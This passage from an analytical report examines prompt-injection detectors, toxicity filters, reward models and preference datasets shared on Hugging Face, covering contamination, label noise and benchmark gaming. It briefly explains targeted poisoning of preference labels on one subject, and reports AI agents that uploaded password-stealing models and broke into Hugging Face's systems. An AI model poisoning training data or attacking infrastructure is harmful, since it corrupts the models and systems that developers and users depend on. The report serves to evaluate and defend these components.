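| ProtectAI v2 | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| Akhi's own classifier | 75.5% | 77.9% |

The deepset detector barely beats the rule, because it flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts. On the test split of deepset's own dataset, it caught 59 of 60 attacks and raised no false alarms on 56 harmless prompts. ProtectAI v2, the best detector on Akhi's prompts, caught only 22 of those 60 human-written attacks, so which of the two detectors looks better depends on the test set.

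Akhi's own classifier scored 100% on a random sample of prompts like those it had trained on, but 75.5% on the main test, which included attack types missing from its training. Adding 24 examples of two missing types raised accuracy on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%. But because the added examples were all attacks, the classifier also began to flag harmless text written in the same forms. For one of the two types, the share of harmless prompts it handled correctly fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. A small team can fix a gap in detection with very little data, but it also needs harmless examples in the same forms as the attacks.

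General language models are an alternative to dedicated detectors. Liu gave two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request and asked whether each tool output tried to make the assistant do something else. At a 1% false-positive rate, the models caught 54–78% of the injections in the two agent benchmarks, fewer than Horizon-Labs' detector, which has only 0.3 billion parameters. The results also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Fomin tested the same Llama model with four prompts and found that its detection rate ranged from 11% to 93%, and its false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 18.9%.

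### What happens in 1,000 tool outputs

In Akhi's test, two-thirds of the prompts were attacks. An agent in normal use would meet far fewer. The table applies rates from the tests above to a hypothetical agent that reads 1,000 tool outputs, 10 of which contain an attack. It uses Liu's 1% threshold for Horizon-Labs and Prompt Guard 2, and shows both thresholds for PIGuard.

| Detector | Attacks caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 990 | Share of alarms that are real |
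|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs, 1% threshold | 8.2 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), 1% threshold | 6.9 | 9.9 | 41% |
| PIGuard, default threshold | 7.3 | 198 | 4% |
| PIGuard, 1% threshold | 0.2 | 9.9 | 2% |
| deepset, rates from Fomin's test | 10.0 | 816 | 1% |
| Rule that flags everything | 10 | 990 | 1% |

At its default threshold, PIGuard catches slightly more attacks than Prompt Guard 2 does at 1%, but produces twenty times as many false alarms. A person reviewing its alarms would see about 27 harmless outputs for every real attack and would probably soon stop looking carefully. Even with Horizon-Labs, more than half of the alarms would be false.

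The general formula for the share of alarms that are real is

d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-positive rate and b is the share of outputs that contain an attack. If only one output in 10,000 contains an attack, Horizon-Labs' share falls from 45% to 0.8% at the same threshold. Improving its detection from 82% to a perfect 100% would raise that to only 1%. Cutting false positives from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%, so for a rare attack, a lower false-alarm rate is worth far more.

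Accuracy is nearly useless for judging detectors when attacks are rare. With 10 attacks in 1,000 outputs, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate, while one that flags everything is 1% accurate, down from 66% in Akhi's test. The best detectors are good enough to use as one layer of protection, but Horizon-Labs still misses about two of the ten attacks. Liu recommends combining a detector with limits on what untrusted text can make the agent do.

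### Toxicity and sexual-image classifiers as data filters

Developers also use classifiers to remove abusive text and sexual images from training data, but there is much less evidence about how reliable these are. Falconsai's explicit-image detector had the most downloads of any model in Laufer and colleagues' data, but the download count doesn't show how often it is wrong. Meta's first Prompt Guard is a reason not to assume that a popular classifier is accurate.

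Open safety classifiers seem to miss toxic text often, since Detoxify gave low obscenity scores even to the messages OpenAssistant's moderators had deleted. They can also miss more in some languages than in others. Meta's smallest Llama Guard is much weaker in Bengali than in English, so a developer who used it to clean a multilingual dataset would probably leave much more harmful material in the Bengali part.

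Wrongly removed text is harder to notice because no user sees an error message. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are abusive. A filter catches 900 of the abusive posts and wrongly removes 1,980 of the 99,000 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 2%. More than two-thirds of the posts it removes are therefore harmless. Because the 2% is an average, it can also hide whose posts the filter wrongly removes most often.

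Now suppose that 5,000 of the harmless posts come from a community whose everyday speech includes words the classifier associates with abuse, and that the classifier removes 10% of those posts.

| Harmless posts | Number | Wrongly removed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| From this community | 5,000 | 500 | 10.0% |
| From everyone else | 94,000 | 1,480 | 1.6% |
| All | 99,000 | 1,980 | 2.0% |

The community wrote 5% of the harmless posts but 25% of the ones the filter wrongly removed. The word bias that Li and Liu found in injection detectors would have this effect in a toxicity filter. It would most affect people who quote insults they have received, use a reclaimed slur among themselves or write in a dialect that the annotators misread. An image filter that relied on bare skin could also remove medical photographs and paintings. A developer can check for this before deleting anything by reading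 a sample of the flagged items from each group or language. This also gives a false-positive rate for the data that the filter will clean.

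## How does a flaw in one component reach other models?

A small bias in a reward model can become a large bias in a chat model trained with it, because training amplifies differences in score. Errors in a preference dataset can have the same effect, since its labels determine the scores. How much a flaw grows depends on the training settings, where in the data the errors fall, and what else the developer trains on.

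### How training enlarges a small error

As in the paracetamol example, reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β ideally makes each answer's probability proportional to π_start(y) × exp(r(y) / β). Dividing the probabilities of two answers to the same prompt gives

π(A) / π(B) = [π_start(A) / π_start(B)] × exp( [r(A) − r(B)] / β ).

Suppose responses A and B are equally good and equally likely before training, but the reward model scores A 0.2 higher because it is longer. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.2/0.1) = e², or about 7.4. When the trained model gives one of the two, it gives A 88% of the time instead of 50%. With β = 1, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.22, and A's share is 55%.

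Fairly small errors in a dataset can produce a score gap of 0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap that best fits the labels is log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the share of comparisons that one kind of answer wins. If annotators should split evenly between long and short answers but pick the long one 55% of the time, the gap is log (0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Training then turns this five-point bias in the labels into a 38-point bias in the model's answers. In theory, DPO on the same labels with the same β gives the same result without a reward model.

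The formula is exact only at the optimum, and Christian and colleagues describe real training as an approximation to it. Stopping training early makes the effect smaller. The 0.2 also has less effect when a reward model's scores are widely spread, because such a model needs a larger β.

An undeserved bonus matters most when two answers are nearly tied. If A should score 0.5 below B, its share would fall to 0.7% with correct scores and to only 4.7% with the undeserved 0.2 bonus. If the starting model gives an answer once in 10,000 attempts, the same bonus would raise that to only seven in 10,000.

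Mixing a flawed dataset with others that lack the flaw dilutes it. If the tilted dataset is one of eight equal parts and the other seven have no tilt, the long answer is chosen in 50.6% of comparisons overall, down from 55%. The trained model prefers the long answer 56% of the time instead of 88%. But if judges with the same bias labeled all eight datasets, mixing them would not help.

When a reward model is used to pick the best of several answers, only the order of the scores matters. If a model gives only answers A and B, each half the time, and a flaw breaks a tie by adding 0.001 to A's score, A wins whenever it appears among four samples, which happens 94% of the time. Picking from four samples can make an answer at most four times as likely, however. Reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty (a small β) has no such limit, so it can make a rare fault common.

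### UltraFeedback's scoring error

The UltraFeedback dataset is a well-documented case of a flaw that reached other models. GPT-4 gave each answer four ratings and a critique with an overall score. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes how Zephyr's training pairs relied on the overall score. An answer whose overall score was wrongly high was therefore very likely to become the chosen answer in its pair.

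Argilla found the error by loading the pairs into its own labelling tool, sorting them by the chosen answer's score and reading those at the top. Some of these answers were poor and had highly negative critiques from GPT-4, yet their overall score was usually 10, the maximum. Argilla found hundreds of such cases and then narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Zephyr's training pairs contained the same error.

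Argilla reported the bug to OpenBMB, UltraFeedback's builder, and told the Hugging Face team. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the Hugging Face team responded quickly and tested Argilla's alternative way of making pairs. This happened soon after the dataset's release. *UltraFeedback*, the paper that introduced the dataset, dates from October 2023, and Argilla's new model, Notus, had leaderboard results dated 29 November.

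If each faulty example belongs to a different prompt, the error affects about 3% of the dataset's 64,000 prompts. Its effect on training could be larger than that share suggests. The chosen answers were very poor, so the rejected ones were probably much better, and DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks opposite to their labels. If, for illustration, 10,000 pairs contained one terrible answer, 2,000 reversals would be a 20% error rate among the pairs that should be easiest to label.

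### Separating the error from the new method

Argilla avoided the faulty scores by averaging the four ratings instead, which changed the chosen answer in about 50% of cases. The bug affected about 3% of prompts, so it can explain at most about three of those 50 percentage points. Almost all the changes came from the different scoring rule, which can pick a different winner whenever two answers are close.

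Comparing the two chat models gives some idea of the combined effect, because Argilla used Zephyr's starting model and training recipe and changed only the preference data.

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, win rate | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, average of seven tests | 52.15 | 52.89 |
| The same average without TruthfulQA | 51.27 | 52.65 |

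Replacing half of the chosen answers made little difference. Notus does slightly better on AlpacaEval and slightly worse on MT-Bench, and both gaps could be due to chance. Its leaderboard average without TruthfulQA is 1.4 points higher, which may be a real gain, but it can't be credited to the bug fix alone. Isolating the effect of the fix would require a third model, trained on pairs still chosen by overall score but with the 2,000 faulty scores corrected. Argilla planned to compare the two scoring rules on repaired data and said it was an open question which works better.

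GPT-4 was also the judge on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* points out that training on GPT-4's ratings and then testing with GPT-4 could be a form of contamination that is hard to measure. If GPT-4 overrates a certain style, a chat model trained on its ratings learns that style and then scores higher on the test, so the flaw looks like an improvement.

### Test questions in the training data

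UltraFeedback also contains questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Sun and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the sources the builders chose for prompts. Zephyr's and Notus's developers trained their models on these questions and then reported TruthfulQA scores. Argilla later wrote that it had not known about the overlap and that the scores were probably not accurate.

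*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) counted 811 TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback, nearly all of the test's 817 questions. natolambert reported the problem to the leaderboard in the discussion *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA* and suggested that it probably gave models an unrealistic boost. Someone replied asking for a list of affected models, with sources, and the discussion was later closed for inactivity.

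The size of the boost is uncertain. When *Unpacking DPO and PPO* trained a model on only the TruthfulQA prompts, its truthfulness score fell from 56.6 to 55.7. This result is believable because 811 prompts are a small training set and preference labels don't teach a model the exact answers the test expects, but it doesn't rule out an effect in a full training run. Notus and Zephyr both trained on the questions, yet Notus scored 54.4 on TruthfulQA and Zephyr 57.5, so the choice of labels may matter too. It is safest not to treat either score as good evidence of how truthful the model is on new questions.

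UltraFeedback is one of several popular training sets that overlap with tests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists others that overlap with tests of programming, mathematics and safety. Researchers found these overlaps by searching for sequences of eight words that appear in both a training prompt and a test question. Liu and colleagues found a similar overlap between Skywork's preference data and RewardBench.

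### Repaired versions and continued use

Several versions of the UltraFeedback pairs exist, and each repair dealt with a different problem.

| Version | Rule for the chosen answer | Affected by the faulty overall scores in 2023 | TruthfulQA prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's pairs, used for Zephyr | Highest overall score | Yes | Included |
| Argilla's first pairs, used for Notus | Highest average of four ratings | No | Included |
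| Argilla's cleaned pairs | Highest average of four ratings | No | Removed |

Ai2 also published a cleaned copy, ultrafeedback_binarized_cleaned. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo named it alongside Argilla's when asking another model's publisher whether that model had inherited the overlap. The name of Ai2's copy suggests that it started from Hugging Face's pairs. If it kept their choices, removing the test questions did not correct the faulty scores.

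The cleaning seems to have worked for TruthfulQA. *SmolTulu* (2024) checked Ai2's later Tülu 3 preference mixture, part of which comes from UltraFeedback, and found an overlap of 0.61% with TruthfulQA, or about five questions, down from 811. The highest overlap among the 17 benchmarks it checked was 2.72%, with PopQA, a set of factual questions.

Fixing a dataset does not fix the models already trained on it. The Notus card listed 24 models that others had made directly from Notus, including five fine-tuned versions and ten merges. All of them started from weights already trained on TruthfulQA questions. Models built from Zephyr have the same problem, and some of their publishers may not know that Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback.

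Researchers still use the paired versions. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained on UltraFeedback Binarized and cite Hugging Face's 2023 release. *MAPES* (November 2026) also used binarized pairs, but first removed those in which the chosen answer had a lower value score than the rejected one. This filter should catch many of the faulty pairs, because Argilla's bug affected the overall score, not the four separate ratings. A dataset's name alone doesn't show whether a copy contains the error, so a careful user needs to check the ratings or record the exact version.

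### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model can also inherit a bias from the language model it was built on, even if every label is correct. Christian and colleagues describe a test of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. Researchers used each model to score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Variations of "Love" scored highest with the Gemma-based model, and variations of "Freedom" scored highest with the Llama-based one.

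They then tested this on ten leading reward models with 54 versions of the question, half of which asked about the worst thing instead of the best. Psychologists had already sorted the answer words into agency words, which concern individual goals (such as freedom, success and ability), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as love, family and friendship). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing, as expected if the models were responding to the meaning of the words.

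The difference is moderate. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3, so even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words. Summarizing the difference as "freedom" against "love" gets its direction right but exaggerates its size.

To find the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models give to these words. The same split was present before any reward training. They also treated one language model as if it were a version of the other after training with a reward. The DPO formula then gives the implied reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. This ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever say, so they weighted it by how likely the word is:

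score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,500 vocabulary entries, and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

More preference data reduces the difference. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, they needed about 100,000 or more to mitigate the difference. The choice of dataset had little effect.

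Several of the small-team reward models were trained on Skywork's first collection, which has about 80,000 pairs and so falls below that level. Even 100,000 pairs are not always enough. A Qwen-based reward model leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma, and training on that many pairs did not close the gap between it and the other two.

Ray2333's reward models still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. These models keep the base model's text-writing layer, which Christian and colleagues suggest may also preserve that model's values, but they did not test this separately.

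A reward model from the same family as the chat model could add to a bias the chat model already has. Suppose the starting model favours "freedom" over "love" by 2 to 1, and the reward model adds an undeserved 0.1 to the score for "freedom". With β = 0.1, the odds become 2 × e, or about 5.4 to 1. The penalty does not correct the original bias, because it keeps the model close to its starting point. *RewardBench 2* found that matching families gave better results in reinforcement learning, so developers may have to choose between higher test scores and a reward model with more independent values.

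It is less certain how much this affects finished chatbots, because Christian and colleagues did not use the reward models they trained to train chat models, and most of their evidence comes from one-word answers. Users are unlikely to notice a reward model's preference for "freedom" over "love" when they ask for help with a tax form. The bias would matter more for advice about careers, families or moral choices, where several answers can be equally well written.

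### How much random error training tolerates

Random label errors appear to do less damage than these cases might suggest. Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs, using four datasets and four language models. They report that reward-model performance was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong.

"Unaffected" is an overstatement, since with 30% of labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy had been 70% (an invented figure), keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%, barely better than guessing. When trained on UltraFeedback, all four models kept 93–95%.

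Random flips weaken a preference long before they reverse it. If people prefer A to B with probability p and a share ε of the labels is flipped, A wins in the data with probability

p × (1 − ε) + (1 − p) × ε.

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, this is 0.66. A still wins, so a reward model can learn the right order, but the score difference that best fits the labels falls from 2.20 to 0.66. The order would reverse only if more than half of the labels were flipped. In Shen and colleagues' models, predicted probabilities also moved towards 0.5 as errors increased. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it doesn't reflect most of this change.

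In reinforcement learning, smaller differences in score push the model less strongly towards the better answer if β, the weight on the KL penalty, stays the same. A developer might lower β to compensate, but that would also increase the effect of any systematic bias in the reward model.

Flipped labels appear to do more harm when a chat model is trained on them directly. Cho and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each of six DPO variants designed for unreliable labels. They compared its answers with those of the same model after ordinary DPO on the unaltered data. A win rate of 50% means the two did equally well.

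| Method | 5% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4% | 35.0% | 26.9% |
| γ-PO | 51.9% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| Dr.DPO | 51.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

With 5% of labels flipped, none of the six methods did clearly worse than DPO on clean data. With 30% flipped, four of them won less than 40% of comparisons. The test has only 80 prompts, which probably explains why two methods seem to do better with 20% flipped than with 5%. UltraFeedback's scoring error affected about 3% of prompts, which is below the level where random flips visibly worsen results, but its errors were not random.

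PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues' method, tries to correct labels during training. For each pair, it checks how far the model has moved towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, compared with the recent average. A value far below average suggests a reversed label, so the method shifts weight towards training on the opposite preference. A value near the average suggests a tie, so the method discourages a strong preference. With 20% of labels flipped, the method ranked a randomly chosen flipped pair as more suspicious than a randomly chosen intact one about 73% of the time. This is useful but far from reliable, and because the method relies on the model's own preferences, it could also reinforce the model's mistakes.

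Another downloaded component, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, judged these comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on unaltered data, PLC-DPO's win rate was 77% with the Skywork judge and 61% when Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the same 80 prompts. The improvement appears with both judges, but its measured size depends heavily on which one is used.

Accurate preference labels also seem to matter more than high-quality answers. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* split UltraFeedback by the strength of the models that wrote the answers, and found that training on answers from strong, middling or weak models made little difference to overall results. It concluded that GPT-4's choices between answers mattered more than the quality of the models that wrote them. A small team with a limited budget would therefore do better to check its labels than to pay for answers from a stronger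 model.

### Deliberate tampering

A reward model that tolerates random label errors may still be vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker chooses which labels to corrupt. Suppose someone reverses 1,000 labels in a dataset of 64,000 pairs. If those labels are spread evenly, the 1.6% error rate would hardly matter. But if they all concern one subject that appears in only 1,250 pairs, 80% of the labels on that subject are wrong. A reward model could then learn the opposite preference on that subject while its overall accuracy barely changed. A test on general questions would probably miss this, so developers need to test the subjects that matter most to them separately.

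The malicious uploads reported on Hugging Face in 2026 attacked the computers of people who downloaded them and did not try to change what a model learns. The one closest to an alignment component was a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text so that software can remove it. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the upload copied the real model card almost word for word and included a program that stole data from Windows computers.

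According to The Hacker News (2026), the fake Privacy Filter topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, before the site disabled it. That is three times as many as Skywork's reward model had in 30 days, but the attackers are suspected of inflating the count. Six related uploads posed as general language models. The real Privacy Filter had no fault, so testing its accuracy would not have protected anyone who downloaded the fake by mistake.

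The other cases involved no reward model, safety classifier or preference dataset. In November, an AI agent uploaded fake Llama and Mistral models that tried to steal passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day and that there were no known victims. Another AI agent broke into Hugging Face's own systems in July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. An intruder who could secretly alter a popular preference dataset would be a much greater danger to the models trained on it.

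Flaws in common software can also expose users of harmless-looking models. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how a crafted repository could run code without the user's permission through diffusers, a Hugging Face library. Hugging Face fixed this in May. In September, CERT/CC warned in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) that Transformers, another widely used library, could save a stranger's code to disk before asking for consent, although it still asked before running the code.

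Some reward models with unusual scoring layers work only if the user agrees to run the publisher's code, so they need particular care. Anyone who runs such a model from an unfamiliar account is trusting the publisher with the security of their computer as well as the quality of the scores. Reading the code first and fixing the exact version to download reduces the security risk, but doesn't show whether the model scores responses well.

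## Does community evaluation catch weak components?

Hugging Face doesn't test uploads for quality, so unless a publisher reports a component's weaknesses, somebody else has to find them. People have found faults through rankings, outside audits and reading the data, sometimes within weeks, but likes and downloads help very little. Their success depends heavily on whether the publisher released the training data.

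### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 work

Ai2 introduced RewardBench in 2024, and it became the standard ranking of reward models. Its pairs of better and worse answers cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the pairs come from existing tests, and some of their prompts also appear in popular training sets such as Alpaca. A reward model may therefore have been trained on some of the test questions.

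RewardBench 2 reduces this risk with new prompts. About 70% come from previously unpublished chatbot conversations that real users agreed to share. *RewardBench 2* reports that the researchers found no overlap with twenty common tests and cut an initial set of about 3,000 prompts to 1,865. They used a different method in each subject to decide which answers were correct.

| Subject | Prompts | How the researchers separated correct from incorrect answers |
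|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to slightly altered versions of the prompt |
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI models had to agree |
| Safety | 450 | An AI judge applied written rules, and people checked every item |
| Mathematics | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, and people checked every item |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program tested whether the answer obeyed the instruction |
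| Ties | 102 | People wrote the items with AI help and checked them |

The ties prompts test how a reward model scores questions with several correct answers, which the original RewardBench did not test. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, so a reward model should score all seven above any wrong answer without strongly preferring red to green. The final score weights the six subjects equally, so one ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one focus prompt.

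The factuality labels are probably the least certain. The researchers dropped the candidate items on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, about 30% of the total, but both models could still be wrong about some of the rest. The prompts also won't stay novel, because they are now public and later training sets can include them.

### What a high rank predicts

The appendix to *RewardBench 2* gives both benchmark scores for the 17 reward models that Ai2 used in reinforcement learning. The table shows how those scores correlate with the results of that training.

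| Use of the reward models | Models included | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | All 17 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Reinforcement learning | The 14 without reversed labels | −0.81 | −0.72 |
| Picking the best of 16 answers | The same 14 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Among the 14 reward models that weren't deliberately spoiled, higher scores went with worse training results. Both rankings seem to predict results well only when the three spoiled models are included. The five models with the highest RewardBench scores produced the five worst results, and they were also the five that didn't match the Tulu model or its training prompts. The model with the lowest RewardBench score of the 14, 76.2, produced the best result.

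The mismatch explains the poor results, but a developer who chose from these 14 models by rank alone would still have chosen badly. RewardBench 2 is the better guide for picking answers. The 0.43 for the original RewardBench could be chance, since it comes from only 14 models.

Gains on RewardBench also stopped predicting gains on other tests. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 leading open reward models and finds that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same. For example, a retrained version of Skywork's first 8-billion-parameter model beats an older model, OffsetBias, by 93.1 to 89.0 on RewardBench, but loses to it by 64.7 to 71.3 on RM-Bench, which tests whether style sways a reward model.

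The top of the ranking was also less varied than it looked, because 16 of the 20 leading models shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. Skywork published this criticism while introducing a new series of models, but its own earlier models were among those it criticised.

### How RewardBench questions got into Skywork's data

Skywork released its first preference dataset in September 2024. By October, its two reward models ranked first and seventh on RewardBench. RewardBench's first author, Nathan Lambert, then found that the dataset and the benchmark shared prompts. He posted the evidence online as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*.

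Lambert's program searched for every sequence of 7 to 13 words that appeared in both sets of prompts. Some matches were clearly copies. A long prompt about a guessing game, for instance, had an overlap score of 2,128, roughly the number of sequences the two versions shared. But one shared sequence was enough to count as a match, so some matches could share only a stock phrase.

| Part of RewardBench | Prompts with a match in Skywork's data |
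|---|---|
| Programming, in six languages | 297 |
| Mathematics | 233 |
| Chat and instruction following | 78 |
| Refusals | 65 |
| Total | 673 |

Each programming language had between 44 and 53 matches, so the 297 may be about 50 problems repeated in six languages.

Lambert traced the overlap to magpie-ultra, a synthetic dataset that Argilla made with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. In the Magpie method, the model generates the user's question itself, so Lambert "would never expect a Magpie dataset to be contaminated". Lambert suspects that Meta trained Llama on the overlapping prompts and that the model then reproduced them. The prompts may instead have entered both RewardBench and Llama's training data from the same popular datasets.

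Liu and colleagues used Lambert's program to clean their Skywork dataset. They removed 4,957 of the 81,973 pairs (6%), all from the part that came from Argilla. The leaderboard flagged the models that Lambert knew were trained on the original dataset. Lambert also published a stricter copy of the dataset, with matching pairs from every source removed.

Liu and colleagues ran the same check on two older datasets.

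| Dataset | Training prompts with a match | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K, from Dong and colleagues | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |
| Skywork 80K, original | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned | 445 | 460 |

Preference 700K overlaps with more of RewardBench than Skywork's dataset did, and developers had already used it to train many of the ranked models. The cleaned Skywork dataset still has matches for about two-thirds of the 673 affected test prompts. Liu and colleagues think the remaining matches are probably harmless. They also trained on a version with every match removed and got almost identical scores.

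Skywork's RewardBench scores rose after the overlap was removed, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the Llama-based model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the Gemma-based one. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs contained preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. They also used a small validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs, which could explain part of the rise.

The type of overlap matters too. Argilla's data contained RewardBench's questions, but the answers came from Llama and the preferences from ArmoRM, so training on these pairs did not simply show a reward model which of RewardBench's own answers was right. The overlap was therefore probably not the reason for Skywork's top rank, although nobody could have known that before the retraining.

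Skywork's developers filtered the dataset further and reached 96.8 on RewardBench with a Gemma-based model, but did not release it. They could not tell whether the score reflected a better reward model or overfitting to the benchmark, so they wanted to test it in reinforcement learning first.

### Testing a reward model without its training data

Skywork released its second series in July 2025 but kept the training data private, so nobody could repeat Lambert's search on it. Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, looked for indirect evidence instead. Zhilin Wang is first author on the papers about Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data and has built reward models that compete with Skywork's.

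Wang was suspicious of the series' best model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 40 million pairs. Skywork reported that the model beat earlier ones on all seven benchmarks and scored 96% on RM-Bench, where the previous best was 86%. These benchmarks don't all reward the same abilities. Other models' scores on two of them had a correlation of only 0.03.

The test used 154 multiple-choice questions from JudgeBench, where a reward model has to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. Each prompt ends with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang thinks the instruction is there to help software find the answer. Wang deleted it, along with the repeated letters in the answers. Each answer still named its chosen letter once, so a reward model that judges the content should do about as well as before.

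| Skywork reward model, 8 billion parameters | Original prompts | Without the instruction | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second series, Llama, 40 million pairs | 80.5% | 66.9% | 13.6 |
| Second series, Llama, 26 million pairs | 74.7% | 70.1% | 4.6 |
| Second series, Qwen | 69.5% | 63.6% | 5.9 |
| First series, Llama, original data | 58.5% | 53.0% | 5.5 |
| First series, Llama, cleaned data | 59.7% | 53.9% | 5.8 |

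All five models did worse, so removing the repeated letters may make the answers a little harder to compare. The first model's drop was unusually large. It lost 21 correct answers, falling from 124 to 103, while the otherwise similar Llama model lost 7. Even on favourable assumptions, the margin of error on that 14-question difference is about ten questions. The difference is probably real, but 154 questions are too few to measure its size precisely.

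The extra 14 million training pairs put the 40-million-pair model almost six points ahead of the other Llama model on the original prompts, but without the instruction it scored three points lower than that model. It still scored 13 points higher than the first series, so this test does not suggest that Skywork's overall progress wasn't real.

Wang offers several explanations. Skywork may have selected pairs that raised benchmark scores, test questions may have leaked into the data, or the Llama base model may already have seen some of those questions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Wang says only that the model has "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmark. The result is also weak evidence about the models that developers use most. Amazon trained Rufus-Air with the Qwen-based model, whose drop was ordinary.

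Skywork has published only some of the information needed to check whether its training data contains JudgeBench questions. It started with the cleaned version of its first dataset, then added public preference pairs from more than 40 sources on Hugging Face. An outsider could search those sources for JudgeBench questions but could not tell which pairs Skywork used in the end. Wang also warns that matching word sequences misses paraphrases and multiple-choice questions with reordered options.

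### Why publishing data can be a disadvantage

Within about a month of Skywork publishing its first dataset, the leaderboard's maintainers had grounds to flag the models trained on it. Skywork kept its second dataset private, and the strongest evidence anyone found was a suspicious drop on 154 questions. This difference gives developers a reason to keep training data private.

Wang argues that rankings therefore penalise developers who publish everything. These developers have little chance to game a benchmark because others can inspect their data, yet they compete with developers whose data nobody can inspect. Wang compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which sellers of good used cars leave because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Developers of fully open reward models might give up for the same reason.

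The incentive is real, but there is little evidence that it has driven developers away from openness. Openness also has rewards: other researchers quickly built on Skywork's first dataset and cited it. Safety classifiers also have this problem. PIGuard's developers published their training data, which let an outsider find the overlap that Mozilla.ai's comparison had missed, but most rival detectors did not undergo such a check.

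Wang proposes that leaderboards label every model by how much its developer has released. A contamination flag alone encourages developers to hide their data, and the label would show which ones had done so. Private test questions would be harder to game, but users would have to trust whoever kept them.

Another proposal is to train the same chat model separately with each reward model and rank the resulting chat models. This would measure what developers care about most, but it would take far more compute than the current test, which runs in about eight minutes for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. *RewardBench 2*'s results also suggest that using a single chat model would favour reward models from the same family.

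### How much data someone has to read

Argilla found UltraFeedback's faulty scores by sorting the data and reading the answers at the top. Reading at random would have taken much longer. If a share p of the scores is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one in n random readings is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

UltraFeedback had about 2,000 faulty scores among roughly 256,000, so p is 1/128. For a 95% chance of seeing one, a reader needs

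n = log 0.05 / log (1 − 1/128) ≈ 380.

At two minutes each, that takes almost 13 hours. A single bad score would also look like an isolated mistake, so the reader would probably need to find several before suspecting a bug.

Sorting helps because the faulty scores were usually 10, the maximum. Suppose 10,000 answers (an invented figure) scored 10, including all 2,000 faulty ones. One in five of them would then be faulty, and reading 14 would be enough.

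| Situation | Share faulty | Readings for a 95% chance of finding one |
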